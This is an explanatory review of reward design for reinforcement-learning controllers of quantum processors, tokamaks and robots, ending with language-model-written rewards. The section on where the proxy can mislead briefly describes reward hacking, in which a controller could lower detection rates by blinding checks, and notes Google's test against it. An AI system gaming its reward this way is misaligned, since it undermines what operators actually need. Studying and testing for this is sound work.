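A decoder can correct any $(d-1)/2$ errors, so at least $(d+1)/2$ must occur together to defeat it. If errors are independent and each has probability $p$, the logical error rate is approximately

$$\varepsilon_L=A\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

Here $A$ is a constant, and $p_{\text{th}}$ is the *threshold*, the physical error rate below which a larger code makes logical errors rarer. Taking logarithms gives

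$$\log\varepsilon_L=\log A+\frac{d+1}{2}\left(\log p-\log p_{\text{th}}\right)$$

When errors are rare, each one triggers a small number of detectors, so the average detection rate $C$ is roughly proportional to $p$. Then $\log C$ equals $\log p$ plus a constant. If $\theta$ stands for all the control settings, their effects on the two rates satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta\log\varepsilon_L=\frac{d+1}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\log C$$

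The gradients of the detection rate and the logical error rate point in the same direction, so any small change that lowers the first also lowers the second. The effect on the logical error rate is larger and grows with code distance.

| Distance | $(d+1)/2$ | Drop in logical errors after 1% fewer detection events | After 5% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 7 | 4 | 3.9% | 19% |
| 15 | 8 | 7.7% | 34% |

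A larger code therefore makes the logical error rate harder to measure but increases the value of each improvement in the proxy. To test the formula, the Google team changed the settings in random directions and measured both rates. The results roughly agreed with the formula for small changes. In a separate distance-7 training run, the improvements in the two rates also had the expected ratio of 4.

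### One epoch of learning

In the distance-5 surface code, the program tuned 1,582 settings. For each setting, it kept a bell curve centred on its current best guess, with a width that determined how far it explored. At the start of each *epoch*, or round of learning, it drew 40 candidates from these curves, each with a value for all 1,582 settings.

The processor runs each candidate for 100,000 cycles, in 4,000 runs of 25 cycles. The program then calculates a detection rate for each of 97 groups, each containing the same detector at different times. It compares each rate with a running average and moves the centres of the curves slightly towards the candidates that produced fewer events. It also adjusts the curves' widths, with a bonus for keeping them wide so that the program keeps exploring and can follow drift.

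At a microsecond per cycle, an epoch needs only 4 seconds of quantum operation. In the experiment it took between 1 and 10 minutes.

This control is more limited than in the tokamak and LIGO experiments. The program looks for one list of settings that works well on average, while the decoder deals with individual errors. The program does not learn what to do in each quantum state or choose new pulses in response to what happens during a run. In reinforcement-learning terms, each candidate is an episode with a single decision, so the program never has to explore the huge state space of 49 qubits. The Google team suggest that a later version could use a neural network to choose settings from recent detection events.

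Low detection rates work as a reward partly because the program cannot choose when to check for errors. If it could, it would get a perfect score by never checking. *Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction* (Bagunu, 2026) studied a controller that does make this choice. Its reward penalised logical errors directly, along with the heat from erasing measurement records. This was practical because the code had only three data qubits. Even with this more faithful objective, some learners got stuck on never checking. The best policy in simulation was to check once, just before the final readout, with 36 to 44% fewer logical errors than any fixed schedule Bagunu tried.

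### Using locality to assign credit

A detector responds only to errors in a small region of the circuit, over a short time. In the distance-5 experiment, each of the 97 detection rates depended on an average of 302 of the 1,582 settings, and each setting affected an average of 18 rates. To adjust a setting, the program uses only the rates which that setting can affect. Leaving out the limits on step size, the estimated gradient for the centre $\mu_i$ of setting $i$'s curve is

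$$g_i=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^{B}\frac{x_i^{(k)}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\left(r_j^{(k)}-b_j\right)$$

Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is the setting's value in candidate $k$, $\sigma_i$ is the width of its curve, and $B$ is the number of candidates. $D(i)$ is the set of detection rates that the setting can affect. The local reward $r_j^{(k)}$ is minus the detection rate, and $b_j$ is its running average. If candidates with a higher value of the setting tend to have fewer events nearby, $g_i$ is positive and the program raises the setting.

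A global reward would include all 97 rates in the second sum. The extra rates do not depend on setting $i$, so they add noise but contribute nothing on average. By the earlier estimate, picking out one setting's effect takes about 6,300 trials when the score depends on 1,582 settings, and about 1,200 when it depends on 302. The benefit is modest at distance 5 because each detector still depends on about a fifth of the settings. If a detector depended on the same 302 settings in a machine with 38,670, that would be less than 1% of them.

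Designers need to know which settings can affect a detector, but not how. If they are unsure about a connection, they can include it, which makes the estimate noisier but keeps it correct on average. The reward has no weights to tune, since every detector counts equally. Some expert work remains. The Google team measured how sensitive the detectors were to each type of setting, rescaled the settings accordingly, and chose the learning rate and other training parameters by hand.

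### Results on Willow and in simulation

Experts had spent days calibrating the processor before training began. Training then reduced the logical error rate by about another 20% on average for both the surface code and a different design called the colour code, with five runs each. For a distance-5 code, the formula implies that a 20% reduction requires only about 7% fewer detection events.

With a distance-7 code, the team reached a record low of about one logical error per 1,300 cycles. A better decoder contributed more to this record than the training did. On data from the same trained settings, a faster standard decoder gave almost twice as many logical errors.

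The distance-7 program trained only on one kind of 25-cycle memory experiment. The learned settings also reduced errors in experiments of 10 to 150 cycles, with a second way of storing the logical information, and in smaller codes on the same grid. The program had therefore improved the underlying operations rather than just adapting to one test.

To study drift, the team shifted several pulse strengths and frequencies during an experiment. Compared with fixed settings, continuous learning reduced the logical error rate by 24% on average and made it 2.4 times more stable, as measured by its standard deviation. When the team also retuned the decoder, the improvements rose to 31% and 3.5 times. However, they retuned the decoder afterwards on saved data, using the logical error rate, so the higher figures do not show what the method could do during a computation.

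After a sudden shift, the settings took about 130 epochs to recover. That would take about nine minutes at 4 seconds per epoch, but it takes hours at the experiment's speed.

In another test, the team scrambled all 1,582 settings of a calibrated processor until the stored information was completely random after 25 cycles. The program matched the expert calibration after about 1,000 epochs. At the start, a reward for logical success would have given it almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every small change would have left the outcome random, but the detection rates still provided a usable signal.

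The largest test simulated codes from distance 3 to distance 15, where the distance-15 code had 38,670 settings. At every distance, the program closed the gap to the best achievable error suppression by about the same fraction per epoch, though it learned more slowly when each gate had more settings. Sivak and Klimov (2026), in *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors*, attribute the similar speed across distances to the local sensitivity of detection events. But the simulation assumed that each gate's error rate depended only on that gate's own settings. It shows that the algorithm can exploit locality at this scale, but whether a real processor that large has the same locality remains to be tested.

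### What the theory guarantees

*Provably Efficient Self-Calibrating Quantum Fault Tolerance* (Gong and Hu, 2026) explains why adjusting settings to lower the detection rate works near a good calibration. If a setting is off by a small amount $\delta$, the unwanted change in the quantum state is proportional to $\delta$, but the probability of an error is proportional to $\delta^2$. Each detection rate therefore curves upwards like a bowl around the calibrated settings. The sum of these bowls is also a bowl, so a program that keeps adjusting the settings to lower the total will reach the bottom. The proof assumes that operators add random operations that make systematic errors behave like random ones.

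A single detector may not respond to every setting, so the sum could still have flat directions. Gong and Hu show that these directions either don't affect the detection rate or arise from coincidences that an arbitrarily small random change almost surely removes.

The algorithm raises and lowers the settings slightly and compares the resulting detection rates. The number of epochs it takes to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest rate grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, so a gap one tenth the size can take 100 times as many. This number does not depend on the code's distance as long as each detector depends on at most $s$ settings and each setting affects at most $c$ detectors, where $s$ and $c$ stay fixed as the machine grows.

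To measure many settings at once, the algorithm sorts them into groups in which no two affect the same detector. It needs at most $c(s-1)+1$ groups. With Google's distance-5 averages of $s=302$ and $c=18$, this limit is 5,419, more than the 1,582 settings on the device. The limit is therefore of little use for a machine of that size, although the actual number of groups may be much smaller.

Gong and Hu also compared their method with reinforcement learning in simulation. Google has not released its implementation, so they wrote their own from the published description. Their simpler method kept detection rates as low as reinforcement learning did, or lower, with fewer measurements per estimate. A version that ignored locality got worse as the code grew. For this task, using a local proxy may matter more than using reinforcement learning.

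The guarantee holds only near the calibrated settings. Farther away, the detection rate can have several low points, and finding the lowest is in general computationally intractable. The recovery from scrambled settings shows that a program can sometimes succeed from a poor start, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

### Where the proxy can mislead

A change in the pulses could also lower the detection rate by making a check less sensitive to errors. The program would then earn more reward while protecting the information less well, which would be reward hacking. To test for this, the Google team paused training after every five epochs and measured the logical error rate with both the original and the learned settings. The logical error rate fell along with the detection rate, so the program had reduced real errors.

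This test uses the measurement that becomes impractical on a large machine. Operators could instead test the learned settings on smaller codes within the same grid, where logical errors are common enough to count. That would catch a blinded check in the tested area but could miss problems that appear only when the whole machine is running.

An average over detectors also treats all detection events as equally harmful. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found on an IBM processor that removing measure qubits with poor two-qubit gates improved the protection of the stored information, while removing ones with poor readout made little difference. Events caused by faulty gates may therefore do more harm than those caused by faulty readout. *Optimized Measurement Schedules for the Surface Code with Dropout* (2025) describes a similar problem with a hand-built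 score for choosing the order of measurements on a damaged chip. The score usually predicted the logical error rate well, but schedules with the same score could have different error rates.

*Preparation Changes the Cost of Calibration for Quantum Control* (Deng, 2026) constructs a case in which the most common detection events do not contain the necessary information. A small surface code experiences one of two kinds of correlated noise. Flipping a particular qubit before and after each idle period reduces logical errors under one kind and increases them under the other. Both kinds produce nearly the same rates of common events, and only rare double errors distinguish them. After 4,600 cycles, even the best possible analysis would misidentify the noise more than 47% of the time.

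In Deng's example, ten thousand trials with specially prepared test states would be enough to choose well, but these states cannot also hold the information for a computation. The example uses a theoretical noise model with perfect measurements, so it shows that such blind spots are possible but not how common they are.

### The cost of exploring during a computation

Most candidates the program tries are slightly worse than its current best guess. This did no harm on Willow, where the team used short test runs and judged performance with the best guess. During a real computation, the extra errors from these candidates would affect the result.

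The Google team simulated this situation for a distance-3 code with 41 drifting settings. Learning during the computation reduced the total number of detection events only if the drift's period was longer than about 150 epochs, or roughly four and a half minutes at a microsecond per error-correction cycle. With faster drift, leaving the settings alone would have been better. Too much exploration added more errors than it prevented, and with too little the program could not keep up with the drift.

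Kamen, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Syndrome-based Calibration Using Gate-Error Amplification*, simulated a method close to Gong and Hu's and calculated how many logical errors to expect while it gathered enough data for one reasonably accurate gradient. The expected number was 108 to 140 at code distance 9, which would make calibration during a computation useless. It fell to 0.77 at distance 15, because the larger code corrected far more of the errors that exploration caused.

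Repeating a gate three times cut the number of measurements further, by a factor of about eight. Two perfect CZ gates, which are common two-qubit operations, cancel each other out, so three in a row do the same as one. But a small systematic error in the gate adds up over the three and becomes easier to detect. With three repetitions, expected failures per gradient fell to between 16 and 22 at distance 9, and to 0.28 at distance 15. With five repetitions at distance 15, they fell to 0.063.

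Even 0.063 logical failures per gradient may be too many, because one failure can ruin a computation and a program needs many gradients to follow drift. At that rate, 16 gradients would cause about one failure. If the trend continues, exploration would cause few enough failures in still larger codes, but no one has yet tested this on hardware.

### Other systems with the right structure

The method should transfer most easily to other quantum error-correcting codes. Gong and Hu's condition covers a large family of codes in which each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit takes part in only a few checks, even if the qubits are far apart. The type of hardware matters less than *crosstalk*, in which operating one gate disturbs many others. The Google team warn that strong crosstalk could slow learning as the machine grows. A quantum processor that does not use error correction may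 have no comparable set of local checks.

A tokamak does not have this structure, because every coil affects the sensors near each part of the wall. But there are only 19 voltages to choose, so attribution is a smaller problem. LIGO is in between, since engineers can treat some of its control loops separately but not others.

Local measurements also have to cover every place where a failure could occur. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the local reward for speed near the merge failed because it did not count cars waiting further back. In a surface code, detectors cover the whole circuit, so a program cannot easily improve one area by moving errors to an unmeasured one.

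Large telescopes with segmented mirrors come closer to meeting these conditions, because sensors along the edges compare each segment with its neighbours. But many tiny misalignments can add up to a smooth bend across the whole mirror while hardly affecting any single sensor. An engineer would still need to measure the full image occasionally to correct the bend.

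## Learning from bare success without human sub-goals

Many machines have no local measurements like those of a surface code. Their designers may still want to reward only success, because such a reward makes it harder for a policy to score well while failing. But an untrained policy hardly ever succeeds in a large state space. Several methods address this by changing how the learner gathers and reuses experience, while still rewarding only success or nearly so.

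### Learning from failed episodes

A failed episode still contains information about how to reach the states it passed through. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their policy receives a goal as an extra input, and every goal comes with a test that any state either passes or fails. The reward is 0 if the new state passes and −1 if it does not. Training repeats four steps:

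1. Choose a starting state and a goal, and run the policy for one episode.
2. Store every step of the episode with the original goal and its reward.
3. Pick other goals that the episode happened to reach, and store the same steps again with these goals and recalculated rewards.
4. Update the policy on a random sample of stored steps.

The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses but not their effects. It requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

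For example, suppose four bits start at 0000 and the goal is 1110. Each action flips one bit. An untrained policy flips the third bit, the fourth, the first, and then the third again, so it ends at 1001 and fails. The table shows the rewards for the original goal and for 1001 as a substitute goal.

| Step | Change | Reward for goal 1110 | Reward for goal 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 → 0010 | −1 | −1 |
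| 2 | 0010 → 0011 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0011 → 1011 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1011 → 1001 | −1 | 0 |

All four actions look equally bad with the original goal, but the substitute lets the learner find that flipping the third bit of 1011 reaches 1001, and that the step before it led to a state one move from success. If success ends the episode, step 4 has a value of 0 and step 3 a value of −1. Never reaching the goal has a value of −50 at the team's discount factor of 0.98. Because one network handles all goals, it can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the goal and apply it to 1110.

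In the team's tests, ordinary reinforcement learning solved this task for up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task for up to 50 bits, the size of the switch panel described earlier, without a reward for the number of correct switches. The gap arises because random episodes rarely reach the goal when there are many bits. An episode of $n$ steps visits at most $n+1$ of the $2^n$ states, so at most about one random episode in 600 finds the goal with 13 bits, and at most one in 27 billion with 40 bits.

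The team also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best substitute goals were states from later in the same episode, with four or eight for each stored step. Using more than eight made the results worse because too few stored steps kept their original goals.

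On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five attempts, and in all five after the team retrained it with noise in the box's position. These were landmark results in 2017, though robots now do much harder tasks.

In the lifting task, relabelling teaches the learner nothing about moving the box if the arm never moves it, because every substitute goal is then the place where the box already was. The team initially had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found that sometimes placing the goal on the table made this unnecessary.

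### Goals that any state can be checked against

To relabel an episode, the program must be able to compute, from any state, a goal which that state satisfies. For a box, the goal is its position. A plasma's shape would also work, since engineers can reconstruct the shape that a discharge produced. Holding that shape for a whole second is a harder goal because no single state shows whether the policy has done it, so the designer would have to add a record of the past to the state.

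The requirement is a serious obstacle on a real quantum processor, though not in a simulator. After a failed attempt to prepare a state, the qubits are in some other, unknown state. The yes-or-no test that Sivak and colleagues used shows only that the attempt failed. Finding a suitable substitute goal would generally take the kind of lengthy reconstruction that their method was designed to avoid.

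Relabelling can also mislead the learner when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a launcher sends a puck to one of ten places at random, whatever its setting. After relabelling, each shot counts as a success at hitting the place where the puck landed, so the learner may overestimate its chance of hitting a chosen place. The copies of the shots stored with their original goals correct this only in part.

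### A dense reward from recorded data

Experiments on a large machine are expensive, but years of records may already exist. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of such records, without new trials. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the records to turn a bare goal into a dense reward.

They first train a model of where the system tends to go after action $a$ in state $s$. The *occupancy measure* gives the probability of each future state $s^+$, with later states counting for less:

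$$d(s^+\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}P(s_{t+k}=s^+\mid s,a)$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, this looks 100 steps ahead on average. The reward for goal $g$ is minus the average squared distance between these future states and the goal:

$$r(s,a,g)=-\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s^+-g\rVert^2$$

Suppose two positions in a maze are both one metre from the exit, but a wall stands between the exit and one of them. A score based on plain distance is the same for both. If recorded runs from the open position stay about one metre from the exit, and runs from behind the wall wander about three metres away, the rewards are −1 and −9 respectively.

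Averaging over many predicted futures would be slow, so the team estimates the reward from the velocities their occupancy model learns, which carry points of random noise to likely future states. For a given goal, the program compares these velocities with the ones that would carry the same noise to the goal. The mismatch is small when the goal is a likely future. A second network learns to predict this mismatch directly, and any suitable offline algorithm can then train a policy on the resulting reward estimates.

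Venugopal and colleagues prove that the new reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the system responds to each action without randomness, and that straight-line distance to the goal increases with the number of steps needed to reach it. The second assumption is false for the two positions in the maze. The theorem therefore mainly covers cases where straight-line distance is already a good guide, and the evidence for harder cases comes from experiments.

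The team tested the method on 13 simulated robot tasks involving mazes, blocks, puzzles and household objects. The table shows success rates for four of the methods, averaged over eight training runs per task.

| Method | Giant maze | Three blocks | Average of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 0% | 7% | 20.0% |
| Learned sub-goals (HIQL) | 72% | 3% | 20.0% |
| Reward from a graph of recorded states (Go-Fresh) | 30% | 18% | 35.8% |
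| Occupancy Reward Shaping | 56% | 37% | 44.2% |

All four methods used hindsight relabelling, so relabelling alone was not enough for the giant maze. Venugopal and colleagues found a likely reason by adding small random errors to the estimated values along good routes through this maze. The value should rise with every step towards the goal, but with the plain reward, even tiny errors often made it fall, especially far from the goal. With their reward, this happened about a tenth as often at low noise.

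The method still struggled with large puzzles in which a robot presses buttons that also change their neighbours, solving only 20% of attempts on the two biggest. When very few sequences lead to success, nearly all recorded futures are far from the goal, and the reward hardly distinguishes them.

### Sub-goals chosen by the learner

HIQL (Park and colleagues, 2023), the method that did best in the giant maze, finds its own sub-goals. It uses the records to learn one value function, which estimates how far any state is from any goal. A high-level policy then learns to propose a state some steps ahead that is much closer to the final goal, and a low-level policy learns to reach that state.

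Suppose the value function estimates the number of steps remaining with an error of about 1%. At 500 steps from the goal, the error is about 5 steps, which is too large to tell whether a single action helped. But the estimate is usually accurate enough to identify a state that is 25 steps closer. Once that state is the sub-goal, the error shrinks to about a quarter of a step, so the low-level policy can distinguish good actions from bad ones.

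The designer must choose how far ahead the sub-goals lie, but not which states they are. The method depends on a value function that is roughly right over long distances and on a low-level policy that can reach the sub-goals the high-level policy proposes. In the block tasks, its success rate was only 6% with two blocks and 3% with three. Learned sub-goals can therefore fail just as human-chosen ones can, and the failures may be harder to explain because no one chose the sub-goals for a reason that others can examine.

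### Recorded data on a tokamak

Venugopal and colleagues also tested their reward on three tasks from the DIII-D tokamak: controlling the plasma's pressure, density and rotation. They had no experiment time on the machine and ran everything on a learned model of it, though they describe the tasks as real-world. Each score is the negative of the total tracking error over an episode, so values closer to zero are better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over four training runs.

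| Task | Learned sub-goals | Best other method | Occupancy Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | −45.3 ± 3.8 | −48.2 ± 11.7 | −44.8 ± 8.4 |
| Density | −49.8 ± 7.5 | −25.6 ± 4.1 | −26.9 ± 6.6 |
| Rotation | −24.4 ± 1.3 | −26.4 ± 5.1 | −22.4 ± 0.6 |

The new reward clearly outperformed the alternatives only on rotation. Its main advantage is that it did reasonably well on all three tasks, while each alternative did badly on at least one.

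Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) compare offline methods more broadly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, using RL4F, a benchmark they built from roughly 18,000 DIII-D discharges. They trained 25 neural networks to predict how the plasma responds, then used these networks both to generate training data and to test the policies. Each policy controls heating, torque and gas to make a quantity follow a target *profile*, which is how that quantity varies from the plasma's core to its edge. The reward is minus the squared error at 33 points along the profile, so the benchmark does not test learning from bare success.

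The table shows the average error for an imitation method, the best method that learns directly from the data, and three methods that first train their own model of the plasma. Each row has its own units.

| Profile | Imitation | Best without a model | COMBO | MOPO | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 17.76 | 13.13 | 8.09 | 8.66 | 8.03 |
| Density | 0.860 | 0.828 | 0.691 | 0.727 | 1.583 |
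| Temperature | 0.323 | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.193 | 0.655 |
| Pressure | 8,775 | 6,017 | 6,096 | 5,199 | 5,358 |

A model-based method had the lowest error on every task, but it was not always the same one. RAMBO, for example, had the lowest error for rotation but the highest of all 12 methods for density and temperature. Two of the model-based methods, MOBILE and BAMCTS, did worse than imitation on rotation, with errors of 26.86 and 24.38 compared with 17.76, although Bao and colleagues write that offline reinforcement learning beats imitation across all tasks. A Chinese news report, 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), describes an extended version, accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which model-based methods lead on all six tasks.

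These rankings may not carry over to other data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) compared many of the same methods on three similar DIII-D discharges, again testing them in a learned model. MOPO, the most consistent method in RL4F, had an error of 84.6, more than twice imitation's 36.5. PPO, a standard algorithm trained in the learned model with no penalty for uncertain predictions, had the lowest error, at 29.5. Sonker and colleagues think such penalties made the other methods too cautious for a small data set.

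The team then ran the PPO policy on the real tokamak. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy sharply increased the gas and slightly reduced the torque, and the rotation fell. The policy responded sensibly to changes but did not remove a lasting error. The rotation near the core also jumped at one point, and the team could not identify why. In simulation, the same policy followed its targets much more closely.

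The records help explain the difference. The team had trained on smooth profiles that a program reconstructs after each discharge, but the live estimates were noisier. The data also spanned more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded the machine several times, so old discharges no longer show exactly how it responds. RL4F cannot measure either problem, because it uses the same model to generate the training data and test the policies.

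### Starting from many different states

A simulator can also start training episodes part-way through a task, as Tracey and colleagues did with their hand-chosen chunks of a tokamak discharge. The learner can then succeed from states near the goal first and work backwards to earlier ones. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) generate the starting states automatically in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*.

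For each task, a person specifies an object to move, its goal positions and the robot's workspace. The program calculates 1,000 ways to grip the object. It also places the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces, which gives a range of nearly finished states. Training then starts from four kinds of situation:

- The object is on the table and the gripper is somewhere else.
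- The gripper is next to the object.
- The gripper is holding the object in the air.
- The object is at or near the goal, with the gripper touching it.

The program discards impossible states, such as objects that overlap. It does not put the four situations in order or require the policy to pass through any of them. To fit a drawer into a cabinet, the policy learned to flip the drawer over and push it in without gripping it firmly. A designer who required a firm grip as a sub-goal would have ruled this out.

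In simulation, the policies succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at fitting the drawer. Three competing methods each learned from 100 successful demonstrations but did much worse when the starting positions varied widely. Yin and colleagues also trained versions that use only camera images and tried them on a real robot. These succeeded in 85% of attempts with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer. A policy that imitated 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2% of attempts at each task.

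The team used one reward for every task, with the same weights throughout:

$$r=1.0\,r_{\text{success}}+0.1\,r_{\text{reach}}+0.1\,r_{\text{dist}}-\text{penalties}$$

The success term is 1 when the object is in place and 0 otherwise. The other two positive terms are dense. One rises as the gripper approaches the object, and the other rises as the object approaches its goal. Each is at most 1 before weighting, and together they can add up to 0.2 to the reward per step. The penalties discourage jerky movement and impossible states. This reward needs no retuning between tasks, but it does not reward success alone, and the results do not establish that varied starting states would be enough without the dense terms.

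Yin and colleagues report that coverage of starting states mattered most and that moderate changes to the weights made little difference. Their main ablation experiments support the first finding. Training on the table leg was slower and less successful with a narrower range of grips, and with too few parallel simulations the policy learned only the end of the task. The paper gives less detail about how the team tested the weights.

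### Rewards for novelty

If no one can place the learner near success, it has to find success by itself. A *novelty bonus* encourages it to try unfamiliar states. A common version counts the visits $N(s)$ to each state and adds

$$b(s)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

to the reward. With $\alpha=1$, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the learner gradually loses interest in familiar places. *Curiosity* bonuses replace the count with the error of a network that tries to predict what will happen.

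Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the counting bonus on their three robot tasks. Positions must be grouped into grid cells before a program can count them, so they tried 44 combinations of bonus size and grid spacing. With the best combination, the learner made only some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks. They also point out that a bonus would not help with the bit-flipping task. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, and almost all remain new however long the learner explores.

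Random noise causes a worse problem, because it keeps producing new observations. Suppose the observation includes ten noisy sensor readings, and each falls at random into one of ten cells. There are $10^{10}$ combinations, so after a million steps nearly every combination the learner sees is still new and earns the full bonus. A quiet state visited a million times earns a thousandth as much. A learner that can choose between the two will stay where the sensors are noisy. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imagined learner that gets stuck in front of a screen of random static. Curiosity bonuses have the same weakness, since no network can learn to predict pure noise.

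Physical apparatus produces plenty of such noise, for example in LIGO's angle sensors and in the random results of quantum measurements. A designer can avoid the problem by counting only quantities that matter, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did when they counted the position of the object relative to its target. But choosing those quantities requires some of the expert knowledge that the bonus was meant to replace.

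### When a plain reward is enough

Some tasks need none of these additions. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a reward of −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal, so the best policy is the one that gets there fastest. They compared this with two other rewards on a simulated two-part arm that has to reach a target. One was a guiding reward based on distance, with a bonus inside the target, and the other gave 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere.

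The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward. But after training, policies with the plain −1 reward reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed there longer. In the hard version, they also scored better on the guiding reward than policies trained on it. Each result is an average over 30 training runs.

Part of the improvement may come from a better definition of success, because the comparison changed more than the reward. The −1 episodes ended only when the arm was nearly still at the target, while the others always lasted 1,000 steps and did not explicitly require the arm to stop. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that simple distance rewards failed on their tasks, in some cases because the arm was penalized for moving the box the wrong way and learned not to touch it.

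These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose policies did far better with expert hints than with the task reward alone. The difference may come from how often an untrained policy succeeds. Vasan and colleagues found that this rate predicts whether learning will work, and suggest aiming for at least 10 successes in the first 20,000 steps. Measuring this takes about half an hour on a robot that acts ten times a second. Designers can raise the rate by changing the time limit on each attempt. With this approach, four real robots each learned reaching tasks from camera images within two to three hours.

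Random quantum states would fail this check even at three qubits, where 20,000 attempts would reach a fidelity of 0.9 about 0.002 times on average.

### What each method requires of an apparatus

| Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Hindsight relabelling | Many episodes, and a way to identify which goals each one reached |
| Rewards or sub-goals from recorded data | Records that cover the routes to the goal |
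| Varied starting states | A simulator that can start from any valid state |
| Novelty bonuses | Safe exploration, and a way to ignore noise |
| A reward of −1 until success | Automatic resets, and an untrained policy that sometimes succeeds |

A tokamak meets few of these requirements outside a simulator. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained for at least 160,000 episodes per task, about nine times the number of DIII-D discharges in the RL4F data, which cover nearly a decade. Exploration can also damage the vessel. The machine's main asset is its records, but they have gaps around the dangerous states that operators avoid. A simulator can start from those states if it models them well. Its designers must also make sure that the plasma, coil currents and vessel wall currents in each starting state are consistent with one another, which is harder than checking that two solid objects do not overlap.

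On a quantum processor, by contrast, 160,000 runs would take about 24 seconds at the speed Sivak and colleagues estimated for real hardware, and a failed run rarely harms anything. But experimenters cannot easily identify the state that a failed run produced, or start the next run from an arbitrary intermediate point. Hindsight relabelling and varied starting states are therefore easiest to use in simulation, which is practical only for small numbers of qubits.

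## Rewards written by language models or learned from people

Learning only from whether each attempt succeeds places heavy demands on an apparatus, so designers of large systems will often still want a dense reward. They don't necessarily have to write it themselves, because a language model can write it as code, or a program can infer it from people's comparisons and demonstrations. In both cases, the expert mainly judges results instead of working out how to guide the learner.

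### How a language model designs a reward

In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a program that uses a language model to write and improve rewards for simulated robots. Many later methods follow a similar loop, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides into five stages:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and often the simulator's source code, then writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
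2. The system checks that each program runs. Some methods also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. The system trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
4. It measures how well each policy does the task.
5. It usually keeps the best candidate and reports the results to the language model, which writes a new batch.

In one run, Eureka searched for a reward for a robot arm that presses a button. The language model wrote eight candidate reward programs, all of which passed the checks. After a million training steps on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of tests and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the language model how each part of that reward, such as the scores for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The language model used this to revise the reward.

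The language model writes the candidate rewards instead of the expert, but each candidate still needs a training run. A search with five rounds of eight candidates trains 40 policies. If a tokamak policy takes two days to train, as in the earlier examples, the search would take 80 days one policy at a time. Training each round's eight policies together would cut this to 10 days, but at 5,000 simulators per policy, it would need 40,000 simulators running at once.

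### What six methods have in common

The benchmark compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the methods give the language model a numerical score for each trained policy. The sixth, RDA, uses a model that can interpret images to judge frames from a video of the policy. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards.

REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD used about a tenth as many training steps and did worse, but by less than the difference in steps would suggest. Later rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the weights after the first round.

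They then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

Neither feedback on each part of the reward, which Eureka relies on, nor general advice on reward engineering had a clear benefit. Their effects varied between tasks, so they may still be useful, but the results suggest that intuition is a poor guide to designing both the reward and the search for it.

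The team developed a simple recipe by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. It makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its plan before writing code, and the system tests each policy at its peak reward. The judge receives numerical data as well as images, and scores each policy twice on a continuous scale. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. On the four tasks, the recipe's average success rate was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's. Another version, which ranks candidates by a numerical score instead of the judge's ratings, needed no further tuning. Across all 21 tasks, the numerical version ranked first and the original recipe second, and both stayed in the top two when the team excluded the tasks used in development.

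These searches produced rewards that differed from the experts'. The team compared the generated rewards with those supplied with each benchmark, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On the ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods tested produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. More rounds did not bring the rewards closer, and being closer did not predict better policies. A good reward for a particular learner can therefore differ from the expert's, as it did in Singh and colleagues' grid world.

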